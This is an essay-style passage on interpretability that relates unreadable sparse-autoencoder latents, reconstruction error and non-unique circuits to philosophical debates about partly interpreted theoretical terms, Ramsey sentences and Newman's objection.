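Many dense latents come in pairs that point in opposite directions. An SAE latent's activation cannot be negative, so a quantity that takes both positive and negative values needs one latent for each sign. Someone who studies only one latent in the pair sees only the positive values or only the negative ones.

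Sun and colleagues then found roles for several groups of dense latents. Some track how far a token is from the start of its sentence, paragraph or text. Others, in the last layer, raise or lower the scores of many words that start with the same letter. Another group separates nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs from words like "the" and "in". All of these roles can be described in ordinary words. Earlier studies had also found features that track position in the text. Someone looking only for topics could miss a feature that means "about forty words into the text".

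One pair was harder to interpret. The text that activates it shows no obvious pattern, and the tokens it promotes are mostly meaningless fragments. It lies unusually far along directions that have almost no direct effect on the model's final scoring of possible next tokens. Such a latent can still affect the output indirectly. Just before the final scoring, the model divides the activation by its size. A large value in one of these directions increases that size, so the division shrinks everything else and the model's predictions become less confident. Consistent with this explanation, removing the direction made the model more confident, and the effect mostly disappeared when the researchers held the divisor fixed.

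The pair's activity also closely follows how uncertain the model is about the next token. This meaning is human-readable, but it describes the model's state rather than the text, so a language model given only example passages would be unlikely to find it. Other latents along the ignored directions had almost no effect on the model's confidence, and their role is still unknown.

Other features may have no fixed meaning. In one text, a pair of latents from a middle layer seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer. In another, the same pair separated healthcare from a press conference. Sun and colleagues pushed the model towards one side of the pair and had a second language model compare the output with examples of each side. When the examples came from the same text, the second model could not determine which side the output matched in about 4% of cases. When they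 came from other texts, this rose to 71%. The pair may work like the words "former" and "latter", which have a constant use but refer to something different each time. If so, a list of topics would not predict when each latent is active, but a description of its role might. The researchers could not rule out that the pair instead represents a general property that is hard to describe.

They explain fewer than half of the dense latents. Some of the rest may be noisy mixtures of ordinary features. Others may together cover the right directions but divide them differently from the way the model does, so each latent would look meaningless even though the group is meaningful.

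Ordinary latents can also look unreadable because of how people examine them. In Llama 3.1 8B, Liu and Deng found that hardly any early-layer latents promote a coherent set of output tokens, but many line up with a coherent set of input tokens. The pattern reverses in the late layers, so checking only inputs or only outputs would make much of the network appear meaningless. Tian and colleagues looked at eight randomly chosen latents that responded reliably to new examples but whose automatic labels scored badly. Most seemed interpretable once people read the examples, though eight is a small sample.

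### What sparse autoencoders leave out

Some of what a model uses does not appear in any latent, because the SAE fails to reconstruct it. The usual score, the share of variation explained, can make the missing part look negligible. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for the language model Qwen 2.5 7B explained 99.96% of the variation in its activations, but about 99.89% of that variation lay along one dominant direction. The SAEs missed a third of the remaining 0.11%, which includes nearly everything that distinguishes one ordinary token from another.

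Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the error left after subtracting an SAE's reconstruction from each activation. They tried to predict this error linearly from the original activation, with each number in the error estimated as a weighted sum of the activation's numbers. For Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, this typically accounted for about half of the error, though the share ranged from 15% to 72% depending on the SAE. A good linear prediction suggests that the SAE consistently misses certain directions, which may hold features it has not yet learned. They call the part of the error that cannot be predicted linearly "nonlinear error".

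The model uses both the linear and the nonlinear part. When the researchers added either one back to the reconstruction and ran the rest of the network, the model's predictions improved roughly in proportion to the size of that part. But larger dictionaries mainly reduced the linear part. In the middle layers, with the number of active latents held fixed, the nonlinear part stayed about the same size as the dictionary grew.

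Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on each part to see whether it contained readable features. The SAE for the linear part left 54% of the variation unexplained, compared with 59% for the nonlinear part. Automatic descriptions of the latents were also about five percentage points more accurate for the linear part. These results fit the view that the linear part contains more features that a better dictionary could find. But the differences are small and come from the errors of a single SAE, so they do not show that the nonlinear part is unreadable.

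The nonlinear part of the error may require a different method, since an SAE can only add up fixed directions. Some of it may also reflect the SAE more than the model. Engels and colleagues could predict half of the nonlinear error from the SAE's reconstruction, but they caution that this is partly because they calculate the error by subtracting that reconstruction.

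## How can a scientific term be useful when its meaning is only partly fixed?

PolarBERT depends on latents that nobody can describe, and physicists similarly make excellent predictions with terms they cannot define completely by what people can see or feel, such as "temperature", "force" and "electromagnetic field". Philosophers call these theoretical terms because they get their meaning from the theory that introduces them. The theory may leave part of a term's meaning open, but people can still use the term to infer one observation from another.

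Philosophers reached this view only after they had tried to define every term by observations.

### Why definitions by observation failed

In 1927 the physicist Percy Bridgman proposed that scientists define each term by the operations they carry out to apply it. The length of a table, for instance, would be whatever someone gets by laying a measuring rod along it. A strict operational definition specifies a test and a result, and the term applies to a thing exactly when the thing gives that result under that test.

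In *The Theoretician's Dilemma* (1958), the philosopher Carl Hempel takes an example from animal psychology. Edward Tolman and his colleagues wanted to define what it means for a rat to expect food at a certain place. They deprived the rat of food, trained it on one path, then blocked that path and opened several others. The rat expects food at the place if, under these conditions, it runs down the path that points straight there.

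The philosopher Rudolf Carnap found a flaw in definitions of this kind in the 1930s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Reconstruction of Scientific Theories* gives his example, "soluble". Suppose we define a thing as soluble in water if and only if it dissolves whenever someone puts it in water. In standard logic, "if A, then B" is false only when A is true and B is false. If nobody ever puts a wooden chair in water, A is never true, so the whole sentence is true of the chair and the chair counts as soluble. In the same way, the definition of expecting food implies that every untested rat expects food.

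One way out is to require that water would cause the thing to dissolve. Hempel thought that philosophers did not yet understand causal necessity well enough to rely on it. Carnap instead moved the test to the front of the sentence: if someone puts a thing in water, then it is soluble if and only if it dissolves. He called this a reduction sentence. The two versions differ only on things that nobody has tested:

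| Object | What happened | Operational definition | Reduction sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sugar lump | Dissolved in water | Soluble | Soluble |
| Iron nail | Stayed whole in water | Not soluble | Not soluble |
| Wooden chair | Never in water | Soluble | Open |

A definition only introduces a word, but Carnap's reduction sentence both gives part of a word's meaning and makes a claim about the world that could turn out to be wrong. It implies that anything that dissolves once will dissolve every time someone puts it in water. If a lump dissolved on Monday, and the same material was recovered and stayed whole when put back in water on Tuesday, the sentence would be false.

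Reduction sentences also let scientists add new tests for a term. If "temperature" meant the reading of a mercury thermometer, nothing could have a temperature below the freezing point of mercury or above its boiling point. Similarly, a psychologist who defines intelligence by a written test needs a new definition when she studies infants or animals. But if the mercury reading is only one test among several, physicists can add other thermometers for colder and hotter things and still refer to the same quantity.

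The philosopher R. B. Braithwaite concluded that scientists must not define theoretical terms fully if they want their theories to grow. Hempel found this too strong, since scientists can replace one definition with another. But he agreed that leaving the meaning open has practical value. Scientists who introduce electric currents or chemical valences treat the observable tests as symptoms of something that exists independently of those tests, which encourages the scientists to look for more symptoms.

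### Correspondence rules

Carnap later decided that reduction sentences suit words like "soluble" but not most theoretical terms. One failed test shows that a thing is not soluble. By contrast, a compass needle that moves near a wire is good but inconclusive evidence of an electric current, because a magnetic storm may have moved the needle. Any one test also covers a limited range. The usual ways of measuring mass, for example, don't work on bodies too small to see or too large to handle.

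Numerical terms such as "length" are also hard to define by observation. Hempel points out that people can distinguish only finitely many observable situations, whereas a length can take infinitely many values. According to geometry, the diagonal of a square with sides of 100 centimetres is 100 × √2 centimetres long, which no fraction equals exactly. Measuring it with rods always gives a fraction, so if "length" meant the result of measuring with rods, geometry would be wrong about the diagonal. Hempel doubts that any argument could settle whether definitions by observation are impossible, and notes only that for most terms nobody has produced such a definition.

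From 1939 onwards, Carnap held that a theory as a whole gives its terms their meaning. In his 1956 version of this view, scientists need theoretical postulates, such as the laws of mechanics, to connect theoretical terms with each other, and correspondence rules to connect theoretical terms with words that people already understand. One of Carnap's examples of a correspondence rule is that if one body is heavier than another, its mass is greater. He also allowed rules that hold only with some probability, which he thought especially important in psychology. In 1958 he counted the correspondence rules as part of the theory.

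Some terms have no correspondence rule of their own. Hempel gives the example of a physical system's microstates, the exact arrangements of its particles. Many microstates look the same to an observer, who therefore can't tell which one the system is in. The theory links "microstate" to observations only through its other terms.

Carnap explained the resulting view in a 1959 lecture, which Psillos (2000) published with an introduction as *Rudolf Carnap's 'Theoretical Concepts in Science'*. One rule describes how to build a thermometer, put it in a liquid and read off a number as the liquid's temperature. This rule gives "temperature" only a partial interpretation, because an ordinary thermometer works within a limited range. The laws of physics extend the meaning by relating temperature to other quantities, but the rules and laws together still do not settle every case.

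Carnap saw no defect in a partly fixed meaning, because it lets later physicists make a term such as "temperature" more specific by adding postulates. He compared this to introducing a number *a* and saying only that it is 1, 2 or 3. No collection of facts can show whether *a* is 1, because the introduction of *a* did not settle it. A question about a theoretical term may be unanswered for the same reason, or because nobody has discovered the answer yet.

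### Four inputs and a partly interpreted term

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theoretical Terms in Science* (2013) attributes an exact definition of partial interpretation to two later philosophers, Marian Przełęcki and Holger Andreas. An interpretation is a choice of what the theoretical terms apply to. It is admissible if it makes all the theory's postulates true while the words people already understand still apply to the same things.

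A sentence can then have one of three values:

- **true**, if it holds under every admissible interpretation;
- **false**, if it holds under none of them;
- **indeterminate**, if it holds under some and not under others.

A simple theory describes four inputs, a, b, c and d, using two familiar properties, P and O, and one theoretical term, Z. Only a has P, and only a, b and c have O. The theory has two postulates: every P is Z, and every Z is O.

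Because a is P, the first postulate requires that a is Z. Because d is not O, the second requires that d is not Z. Neither postulate decides the matter for b or c. That leaves four admissible interpretations, in which Z applies to:

1. a only
2. a and b
3. a and c
4. a, b and c

Each sentence about Z gets its value from these four:

| Sentence | Holds under | Value |
|---|---|---|
| a is Z | 1, 2, 3, 4 | True |
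| d is Z | none | False |
| b is Z | 2, 4 | Indeterminate |
| At least two inputs are Z | 2, 3, 4 | Indeterminate |
| b is Z or b is not Z | 1, 2, 3, 4 | True |

The whole sentence in the last row holds under all four interpretations because either "b is Z" or "b is not Z" holds under each one, even though both are indeterminate on their own. This is why people can reason with a partly interpreted term as usual. Andreas showed that the standard rules of deduction remain valid when a theory allows a range of interpretations.

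Scientists narrow the range of interpretations by adding postulates. Suppose they discover a second test, Q, which only b passes, and add the postulate that everything that passes Q is Z. This rules out interpretations 1 and 3, so "b is Z" becomes true and only c remains open. If they also find that Z applies to an odd number of these inputs, only interpretation 4 is left, and Z has a complete interpretation for these four inputs.

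New postulates do not have to mention a test. Suppose the scientists had started from the original four interpretations and added the postulate that b is Z if and only if c is. This would leave only interpretations 1 and 4. "b is Z" would still be indeterminate, but settling it for b would also settle it for c.

The term Z is useful even before anyone adds a postulate. Someone who learns that an input is P can infer that it is Z, and from that infer that it is O. The prediction doesn't depend on whether Z applies to b or c.

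### The theoretician's dilemma

If Z serves only to get from P to O, it seems we could leave it out and say that every P is O. Hempel turned this thought into an argument against theoretical terms in general, which he called the theoretician's dilemma. Terms that don't connect observations with each other have no use, and terms that do could be replaced by a law that connects the observations directly, so theoretical terms are unnecessary in either case.

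He illustrates the first half of the argument with floating. The rule that wood floats on water and iron sinks has exceptions, such as very dense wood and hollow iron balls. A better law is that a solid floats on a liquid if its specific gravity is lower than the liquid's. A block that weighs 600 grams and has a volume of 1,000 cubic centimetres has a specific gravity of 0.6. Water's is 1, so the block floats. But specific gravity is weight divided by volume, so we can state the law with that quotient instead of the term and make the same predictions.

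The psychologist B. F. Skinner used the same reasoning against theories that put unobservable mental states between a stimulus and a response. If the stimulus determines the state and the state determines the response, psychologists can study how the response depends on the stimulus and skip the state.

Other psychologists defended the intermediate step. Tolman and Kenneth Spence argued that the direct relation may be too complicated for anyone to find without breaking it into simpler parts. Clark Hull, who attributed a "habit strength" to animals, defended the step for a different reason. An animal's behaviour today may depend on training that ended weeks ago. Hull did not believe that an event could act directly across such a gap, so he concluded that something presently in the animal must carry its effect.

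These are practical reasons to keep theoretical terms, but they don't show that we couldn't remove the terms in principle. Specific gravity is easy to remove because we can replace it with its complete definition, but a partly interpreted term has no such definition.

A short proof shows that the missing definition does not matter for deduction. If a theory and its correspondence rules allow someone to deduce a prediction from some data, they also imply the sentence "if these data, then this prediction", which contains no theoretical terms. So someone could keep all the implied sentences that contain no theoretical terms, discard the theory, and still deduce the same predictions from the same data.

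### Craig's theorem

The collection of sentences is usually infinite, and it may have no mechanical test for whether a given sentence belongs to it. Someone could derive the theory's consequences one after another and wait for the sentence to appear, but a sentence that has not appeared yet may still appear later. Without such a test, the collection is of little use as a set of axioms, because nobody can reliably check whether a given sentence is one of them.

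The logician William Craig solved this problem in a theorem he published in 1953. If a theory's terms, postulates and rules of deduction all have mechanical tests, then there is another theory that uses only the old vocabulary, has a mechanically checkable list of axioms, and has exactly the same consequences in that vocabulary. Hempel notes that practically every scientific theory that can be stated precisely meets these conditions. The line between old and theoretical terms can be drawn anywhere, as long as it is definite.

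The construction starts by listing the original theory's consequences in the old vocabulary as S1, S2, S3 and so on, in the order a systematic search derives them. The first axiom of the new theory is S1, the second is "S2 and S2", the third is "S3 and S3 and S3", and so on. Repeating a sentence does not change what it implies, but the number of repetitions shows its place on the list. To check whether "S and S and S" is an axiom, one can run the search as far as the third sentence and see whether it is S.

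Craig's replacement is unwieldy because it has infinitely many axioms and none of them is simpler than the prediction it yields. Suppose a small theory about stars uses one theoretical term, "outranks". Its postulates are that at least one star exists, that for every star, some star outranks it, that no star outranks itself, and that if one star outranks a second and the second outranks a third, the first outranks the third. It follows that there are at least two stars, at least three, and so on. In ordinary first-order logic, no finite list of sentences about stars alone has all these consequences. A few postulates therefore become an endless list, and the only general way to generate the list is to go back to the theory it was supposed to replace. The Ramsey sentence is a more compact replacement, which states only that some properties play the roles the theory describes.

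Craig's theorem therefore proves the first half of the dilemma if the only purpose of a theory is to let people deduce some observations from others. It does not make theories without theoretical terms easier to discover or use.

### Predictions that are only probable

Hempel replies to the dilemma that scientists also need theories for non-deductive inferences. In his example, chemists know that white phosphorus smells of garlic, dissolves in turpentine, vegetable oils and ether, and burns the skin. Their theory also states that it has an ignition temperature of 30 °C, and that anything with this ignition temperature bursts into flame in warmer air. "White phosphorus" and "ignition temperature" are the theoretical terms.

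A chemist finds a substance with all five observable properties. She cannot deduce that it is white phosphorus, because something else might have the same properties. But she has good reason to think it is, and if she is right, it will burst into flame in air above 30 °C. She has used an inference that is only probable to predict one observation from others.

Applying Craig's method to this theory leaves nothing useful. All its postulates would be true if white phosphorus did not exist and nothing ignited at 30 °C, whatever else was the case. So the theory has no consequences in the old vocabulary except trivial logical truths. Craig's replacement preserves only what can be deduced about observations, so it keeps those truths and loses the prediction that the chemist wanted.

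The first postulate of the four-input theory gives a sufficient condition for Z, whereas the chemist has only necessary conditions for white phosphorus. Anyone who sees that an input is P can therefore be certain that it is Z, so "every P is O" follows by deduction.

Hempel's argument has a weakness, because evidence for a theoretical claim is not always evidence for what the claim implies. A chemist might have 100 samples, for example. Ten are white phosphorus, and all ten smell of garlic and catch fire. Ten others smell of garlic but do not catch fire. Of the 80 that don't smell of garlic, 60 catch fire. If the chemist picks a sample at random and smells garlic, the chance that it is white phosphorus rises from 10% to 50%, but the chance that it will catch fire falls from 70% to 50%.

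The argument works better when the evidence makes the theoretical claim very probable. If all five properties together make it 95% likely that the sample is white phosphorus, the chance of a fire is at least 95%. A critic may answer that the chemist could adopt the direct rule that substances with these five properties usually catch fire in warm air. But until someone has warmed such a substance, her only reason to believe the rule comes from the theory. Philosophers argued about the reply for years. Israel Scheffler, Keith Lehrer and Raimo Tuomela defended versions of it, while Herbert Bohnert, Clifford Hooker, Wolfgang Stegmüller and James Cornman opposed it.

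### Objections to partial interpretation

Hilary Putnam complained in 1962 that philosophers had been using the phrase "partial interpretation" without defining it. He considered whether it could mean that a theory's terms have a range of admissible interpretations, but objected that this would make a false theory meaningless. If a theory makes a false prediction, no interpretation of its theoretical terms can make all its postulates true while the familiar words keep their usual meanings, so those terms would have no admissible interpretation. Yet people understand "force" in classical mechanics even though they know the theory does not hold everywhere.

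If d in the four-input theory also turns out to be P, the postulates imply that d is Z and therefore O. But d is not O, so no interpretation of Z satisfies both postulates. Under the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's definition, the postulates then stop constraining Z, and all 16 ways of applying Z to the four inputs count as admissible. So "a is Z" is no longer true, even though nothing about a has changed.

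Andreas repaired the definition in 2018 by admitting the interpretations that satisfy the postulates as far as possible when none satisfies every postulate in every case. In the example, every interpretation has to violate one of the two postulates for d, but none has to violate either for a, b or c. The best interpretations therefore still make "a is Z" true and leave b and c open, and they now leave d open too. The repaired definition is much closer to how physicists treat classical mechanics.

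Other objections concern Carnap's assumption that people fully understand observational terms and use them to interpret the rest. Peter Achinstein pointed out in 1965 that physicists can be said to observe electrons and alpha particles in a cloud chamber, where the particles leave visible tracks. Grover Maxwell objected that if only unaided perception counts as observation, then a person who wears glasses observes nothing through them. Putnam added that some ordinary observational words apply to things that nobody can see. Newton, for example, used colour words for the tiny particles that he thought made up light.

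Carnap had already conceded much of this, since he held that observability is a matter of degree and that philosophers draw the line between observable and unobservable where it suits their purpose. To answer Putnam's objection, he would have needed separate words for the red of a visible thing and the red of a particle. An artificial language could have both words, but scientists do not talk that way.

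David Lewis avoided the problem in 1970 by sorting words according to whether people understood them before the theory in question, instead of whether they were observational. He called the words people already understood O-terms, where the O stands for "old", and these could include words that are not observational. "Electron" can then be a theoretical term in the theory that introduced it and an O-term in a theory of chemical bonds. Hempel had proposed something close to this in 1958, when he allowed scientists to interpret a theory with any words that they already understood and all applied in the same way, such as "elastic" or "hungry", even if these were not strictly observational.

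Lewis's approach also weakens the objection, which Norwood Russell Hanson, Paul Feyerabend and Thomas Kuhn made in different forms, that people's theories influence what they observe. An old term may depend on older theories as long as it does not depend on the new one. But old terms may themselves be only partly interpreted. Carnap could assume that "red" and "warmer than" have complete meanings, but if a theory of chemical bonds uses "electron" as an old term, whatever is unsettled about the meaning of "electron" remains unsettled in the new theory.

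Hempel later lost confidence in the framework. In *On Hempel on Hempel*, Lutz quotes a lecture in which Hempel called the standard account of theories misleading in several respects, though "not strictly untenable", and named *The Theoretician's Dilemma* as an example of his own reliance on it.

Old vocabulary is a better starting point for interpretability research than observation, because a feature is readable if people can describe it in words they already understand. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues described PolarBERT's latents with terms like "total charge" and "auxiliary pulse". Nobody can see an electric charge, but physicists understood the word long before anyone trained PolarBERT.

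### What remains open about a latent

Carnap and Hempel were thinking of physics and psychology, so treating an unreadable latent as a partly interpreted term is only an analogy. It fails in an important way, because researchers can measure a latent's value on any input. The postulates in the four-input example leave open whether Z applies to b, but if Z were a latent, researchers could run the network on b and check its value. They would therefore never face the problem of the chair that nobody has put in water.

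Researchers also would not need a theory to measure a latent, because they can calculate its value from the input, the network's weights and the SAE's weights without assuming anything about what the latent means. In physics, every way of measuring a force relies on some law of mechanics, and a gas thermometer relies on a law about how gases expand. The philosopher Joseph Sneed saw a circle in this, because physicists need the laws to measure the quantity and need measurements of the quantity to test the laws.

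The theoretician's dilemma also has less force for a latent. Dropping a theoretical term means writing a different theory with the same observable consequences, but removing a latent can change what the network computes, as it did with PolarBERT's dense latent. Another network might well make the same estimates without such a latent. But interpretability researchers want to explain how this network makes them, and a list of its inputs and outputs would not do that.

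The analogy holds better if a latent is only an instrument for detecting a feature of the network itself. The latent's value is then like a thermometer reading, which researchers can always take, but they have to argue that it tracks something in the network and not a quirk of the dictionary. SAEs trained from different random starts may give different readings, as two thermometers can, and researchers then have to decide which, if any, to trust.

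Even when all the readings agree, they may not settle which property a latent stands for. Suppose a latent in the hospital network is active on discharge notes a and b but not on c or d. The patients in a, b and c are seriously ill, while only a and b use a particular ward's template. The latent is right about all four notes if it stands for the template, but misses c if it stands for serious illness. It could still stand for illness, because latents can fail to respond to much of what they stand for, as Tian and colleagues found.

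Researchers could test the latent on notes about seriously ill patients from other wards. Measuring the same four notes again would not help, since nobody disputes those values. If the latent stayed inactive on hundreds of the new notes, researchers could keep saying that it stands for illness only by assuming an implausible number of misses. Each such test narrows the range of candidates, just as a new postulate narrows the range of admissible interpretations. However, researchers can only compare candidates they have thought of, and the right one for an unreadable latent may be a property they do not yet have a term for.

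## Does a feature's role determine what it stands for?

A description of a role can pick out something that nobody has a word for. In 1846 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier calculated that an unseen planet was disturbing the orbit of Uranus. He could refer to it as "whatever is causing the disturbance" before anyone had identified Neptune. Researchers could likewise say that an unreadable latent stands for whatever property plays a certain role between the network's inputs and outputs. But if several properties could play that role, this description doesn't determine which one the latent stands for.

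### Replacing a term with its role

The philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey showed in 1929 how to state a theory using roles alone. His method replaces each theoretical term with a variable and says that something fits. The four-input theory has two postulates, that every P is Z and that every Z is O, so its Ramsey sentence is:

*There is a property X such that every P is X and every X is O.*

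This is equivalent to "every P is O". If there is such an X, then anything that is P is also X, and therefore O. Conversely, if every P is O, then P itself can serve as X, because every P is P.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a Ramsey sentence has the same consequences in the old vocabulary as the original theory. Unlike Craig's infinite list of axioms, it is a single sentence, but it must make claims about properties in general as well as about objects.

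The Ramsey sentence also can't be split into separate translations of each claim about Z. "Some property plays Z's role and b has it" is true, because a property that applies to both a and b can play that role. "Some property plays Z's role and b lacks it" is also true, because a property that applies only to a can play it too. Since both sentences are true, they can't be translations of "b is Z" and "b is not Z", which contradict each other. Ramsey compared theoretical sentences to the sentences of a story that begins "Once upon a time", which make no complete claim outside the story.

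### One realiser, several or none

Philosophers call whatever plays the roles in a theory its realiser. The four-input theory has four realisers, one for each admissible interpretation of Z.

Carnap accepted this, and in 1958 he divided a theory into two sentences. The Ramsey sentence makes the factual claim. The second sentence gives the theory's terms their meaning, which is that they refer to things that play the roles, if anything does. In 1961 he defined theoretical terms with a logical operator that means roughly "some thing or other that fits this description". On this definition, Z refers to one of its four realisers, but nothing determines which one.

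In 1970, Lewis held that a theoretical term refers to something only if the theory has exactly one realiser, meaning only one set of things fits what the theory says. "Neptune" refers because exactly one planet disturbs Uranus in the way Le Verrier described. Le Verrier later attributed an irregularity in Mercury's orbit to another unseen planet, named Vulcan. No such planet exists, so "Vulcan" refers to nothing. Under Lewis's rule, a term with several realisers also refers to nothing.

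| Realisers | Carnap | Lewis |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly one | The term refers to it | The term refers to it |
| Several | The term refers to one of them, but nothing settles which | The term refers to nothing |
| None | The theory's factual claim is false | The term refers to nothing |

Lewis's rule is very strict. In the hospital example, if serious illness and one ward's template both fit everything researchers know about a latent's role, the latent would stand for nothing. The rule could also leave ordinary scientific terms without a referent. Gerhard Schurz pointed out in 2005 that observations rarely determine a term completely. For example, they determine an object's temperature only if someone has measured it, at least indirectly. But Carnap and Lewis agree about what Z refers to once new postulates have ruled out all but one interpretation.

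### Newman's objection

In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman raised a deeper problem in response to Bertrand Russell, who had argued that physics tells us only about the structure of the world and not about what has that structure. Newman objected that if there are enough things, a relation with the required structure almost always exists.

Suppose someone claims that a hidden relation ranks four discharge notes from first to last. If there are four notes, this must be true, because any of the 24 possible orderings is such a ranking. So we learn from the claim only that there are four notes.

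The theory that used the word "outranks" for stars has the same problem. Its Ramsey sentence is true if some relation orders the stars with none at the top, and such a relation exists exactly when there are infinitely many stars. The Ramsey sentence therefore requires only that the number of stars be infinite, whether "outranks" meant "is brighter than" or "is older than".

William Demopoulos and Michael Friedman revived the objection in 1985 and applied it to Ramsey sentences in general. If a theory is consistent, everything it implies about observable things is true, and the world contains the right number of things, then the theory's Ramsey sentence is true as a matter of logic. So a Ramsey sentence gives almost no information about the unobservable world beyond how many things are in it.

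The usual reply is that only natural properties should count. Having an electric charge is a natural property, while being on someone's list is not. Lewis gave this reply in 1984 to Putnam, who had argued that one can always reassign what a theory's words refer to and still make all its sentences true. Stathis Psillos and Schurz adopted similar restrictions. Under such a restriction, the claim that something ranks the four notes could be false, because perhaps no natural property puts them in order.

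The restriction does not guarantee a single realiser, though. Suppose that in the four-input example no natural property applies to only a and b, or to only a and c. That removes two of the four realisers and leaves P and O. If both are natural properties, Z could still stand for either.

Lewis's appeal to natural properties is also hard to apply to unreadable features. He thought that some properties are natural whether or not anyone recognises them, but researchers have to judge for themselves which ones are. A property may look arbitrary to them only because they have no word for it. If they count only the properties that strike them as natural, they rule out unreadable features without examining them.

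### Matching a network to an algorithm

Philosophers of computation met a similar problem when they asked what it takes for a physical system to run a program. One early answer was that the system's states must map onto the program's states and change as the program's do. John Searle objected that by this standard the wall behind him was running a word processor, since some pattern of moving molecules in it would match the program.

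*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) traces the stricter answers that followed. David Chalmers required the parts of the system to have the same causal relationships as the parts of the program. Geiger and colleagues make this requirement precise with a theory called causal abstraction. In this theory, an algorithm describes a network if the network's states can be translated into the algorithm's states so that changing part of the network always has the effect the algorithm predicts.

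Much then depends on which translations researchers allow. Geiger and colleagues give an example that amounts to a machine that receives two pairs of bits and outputs 1 if both pairs match or neither does. It stores two bits, one for whether the first pair matches and one for the final answer. No part stores whether the second pair matches. But the second pair matches exactly when the two stored bits are equal, so researchers can redescribe the machine as checking each pair separately and then comparing the results. Interventions fit this description too. To "change" the result for the second pair, researchers flip the stored answer, and the output flips as the new description predicts.

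What an internal state represents depends partly on its causes and effects, and the translation determines which states there are. The translation therefore helps determine if the machine represents whether the second pair matches. For this reason, Geiger and colleagues warn that loose rules for translation may allow too many claims about what a system represents.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove how bad this can get. If researchers may use any reversible translation, they can match a network to every algorithm that solves the same task, even when they test the match by swapping in values from other inputs. The theorem has five assumptions:

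- One could list the possible inputs one by one, as is true of texts.
- Different inputs always produce different activations.
- Every layer has some activation that leads to each possible output.
- The steps of the algorithm fit into the order of the network's layers.
- The network solves the task.

The translation can work much like a lookup table. Because every input produces a different activation, the translation can identify the input, look up what the algorithm would output, and choose an activation that makes the rest of the network produce the same output.

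Sutter and colleagues also tried this on Pythia language models. In a typical text, Juana and Kristi find a mango, Kristi gives it to someone, and the model should continue with "Juana". The candidate algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the giver is the person named first. If so, the algorithm answers with the second name, and otherwise with the first.

To test a translation, the researchers ran the model on the mango text and replaced the part of the activation that was supposed to hold this variable. They took the new value from a text in which the person named first was the giver. If the model used the algorithm, it should now answer "Kristi". The translation's score is the share of these swaps after which the model gives the algorithm's answer.

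When the translation could be a complicated non-linear network, it scored 100% on Pythia models with random weights, which cannot do the task. The largest model tested began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the most complex translation scored close to 100% throughout training. A high score therefore does not show that the model uses the algorithm, because the translation may have supplied the algorithm itself. Linear translations, which can only pick out directions, came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model.

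Sutter and colleagues' theorem closely resembles Newman's objection, though they do not discuss him. Just as Newman could build a relation with almost any structure if he had enough objects, the translation can build variables with almost any causal role if the network has enough distinct activations. The analogy is imperfect because the theorem also requires the later layers to be able to produce every output, which depends on what the network can do and not just on how many states it has.

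### Several circuits for one behaviour

A network can have several explanations even when the translations are very simple. The invented network below has two internal neurons and computes "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

| Inputs | Neuron 1 (sum of inputs) | Neuron 2 (sum minus 0.5, or 0 if negative) | Output (3 × neuron 1 − 4 × neuron 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
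| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |

Two ways of labeling the neurons fit every row of the table. In the first, neuron 1 stands for "at least one input is 1", which is true whenever its value is 1 or more, and neuron 2 stands for "both inputs are 1", which is true when its value is 1.5. The output is then "at least one, but not both". The labels can also be swapped, because neuron 1 reaches 2 only when both inputs are 1, and neuron 2 is above zero whenever at least one is.

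An intervention can decide between the two sets of labels. Suppose the inputs are 0 and 1, and a researcher sets neuron 1 to 0, the value it has when both inputs are 0. If neuron 1 stands for "both inputs are 1", the output should not change, because that was already false. If it stands for "at least one input is 1", the output should drop from 1 to 0. The output falls to −2, which counts as 0 if all values below 0.5 do, so the original labels were right.

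In practice, several explanations often remain possible after interventions. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained an XOR network with two internal layers of three neurons, small enough to search exhaustively. They found 85 circuits, parts of the network that still compute XOR perfectly when everything else is removed. On average, each circuit had 535.8 interpretations, in which every neuron stood for some logical operation and the operations fitted together.

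They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and searching for groups of neurons that responded to interventions as each algorithm predicted. Both algorithms had perfect matches in the network, 159 in total.

The problem was worse in larger networks. As the internal layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches to an algorithm rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had only one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four tasks.

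These are tiny networks with simple tasks, and no one can run the same search on a language model. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone. A circuit counts as perfect in this search if it can do the task on its own, even if the whole network doesn't rely on it. Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers should also have to show why the parts they leave out don't matter, which might eliminate many of these circuits.

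### Several dictionaries for one network

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) restrict the choice to sums of a few fixed directions, but this is not enough to determine the latents either. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. For an SAE with about 131,000 latents on one part of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the latents were shared between runs. The latents were more consistent across runs in a ReLU SAE with a penalty on their total activity than in a newer design that keeps a fixed number of latents active.

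The features an SAE finds also depend on the size of its dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether a large enough SAE would find features that cannot be divided further. They trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first and found that many were sums of simpler directions. A latent for Einstein, for example, split into directions for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They also moved latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones. Some added information that the smaller SAE had missed, while others had much the same function as latents it already contained. A larger dictionary therefore includes features that a smaller one leaves out, but some of its features can still be divided.

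In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) question whether this is a failure. Biologists study cells, organs and whole animals without asking which is the correct way to divide up living things. Researchers might likewise need one dictionary to control a network's output and another to understand how it generalises.

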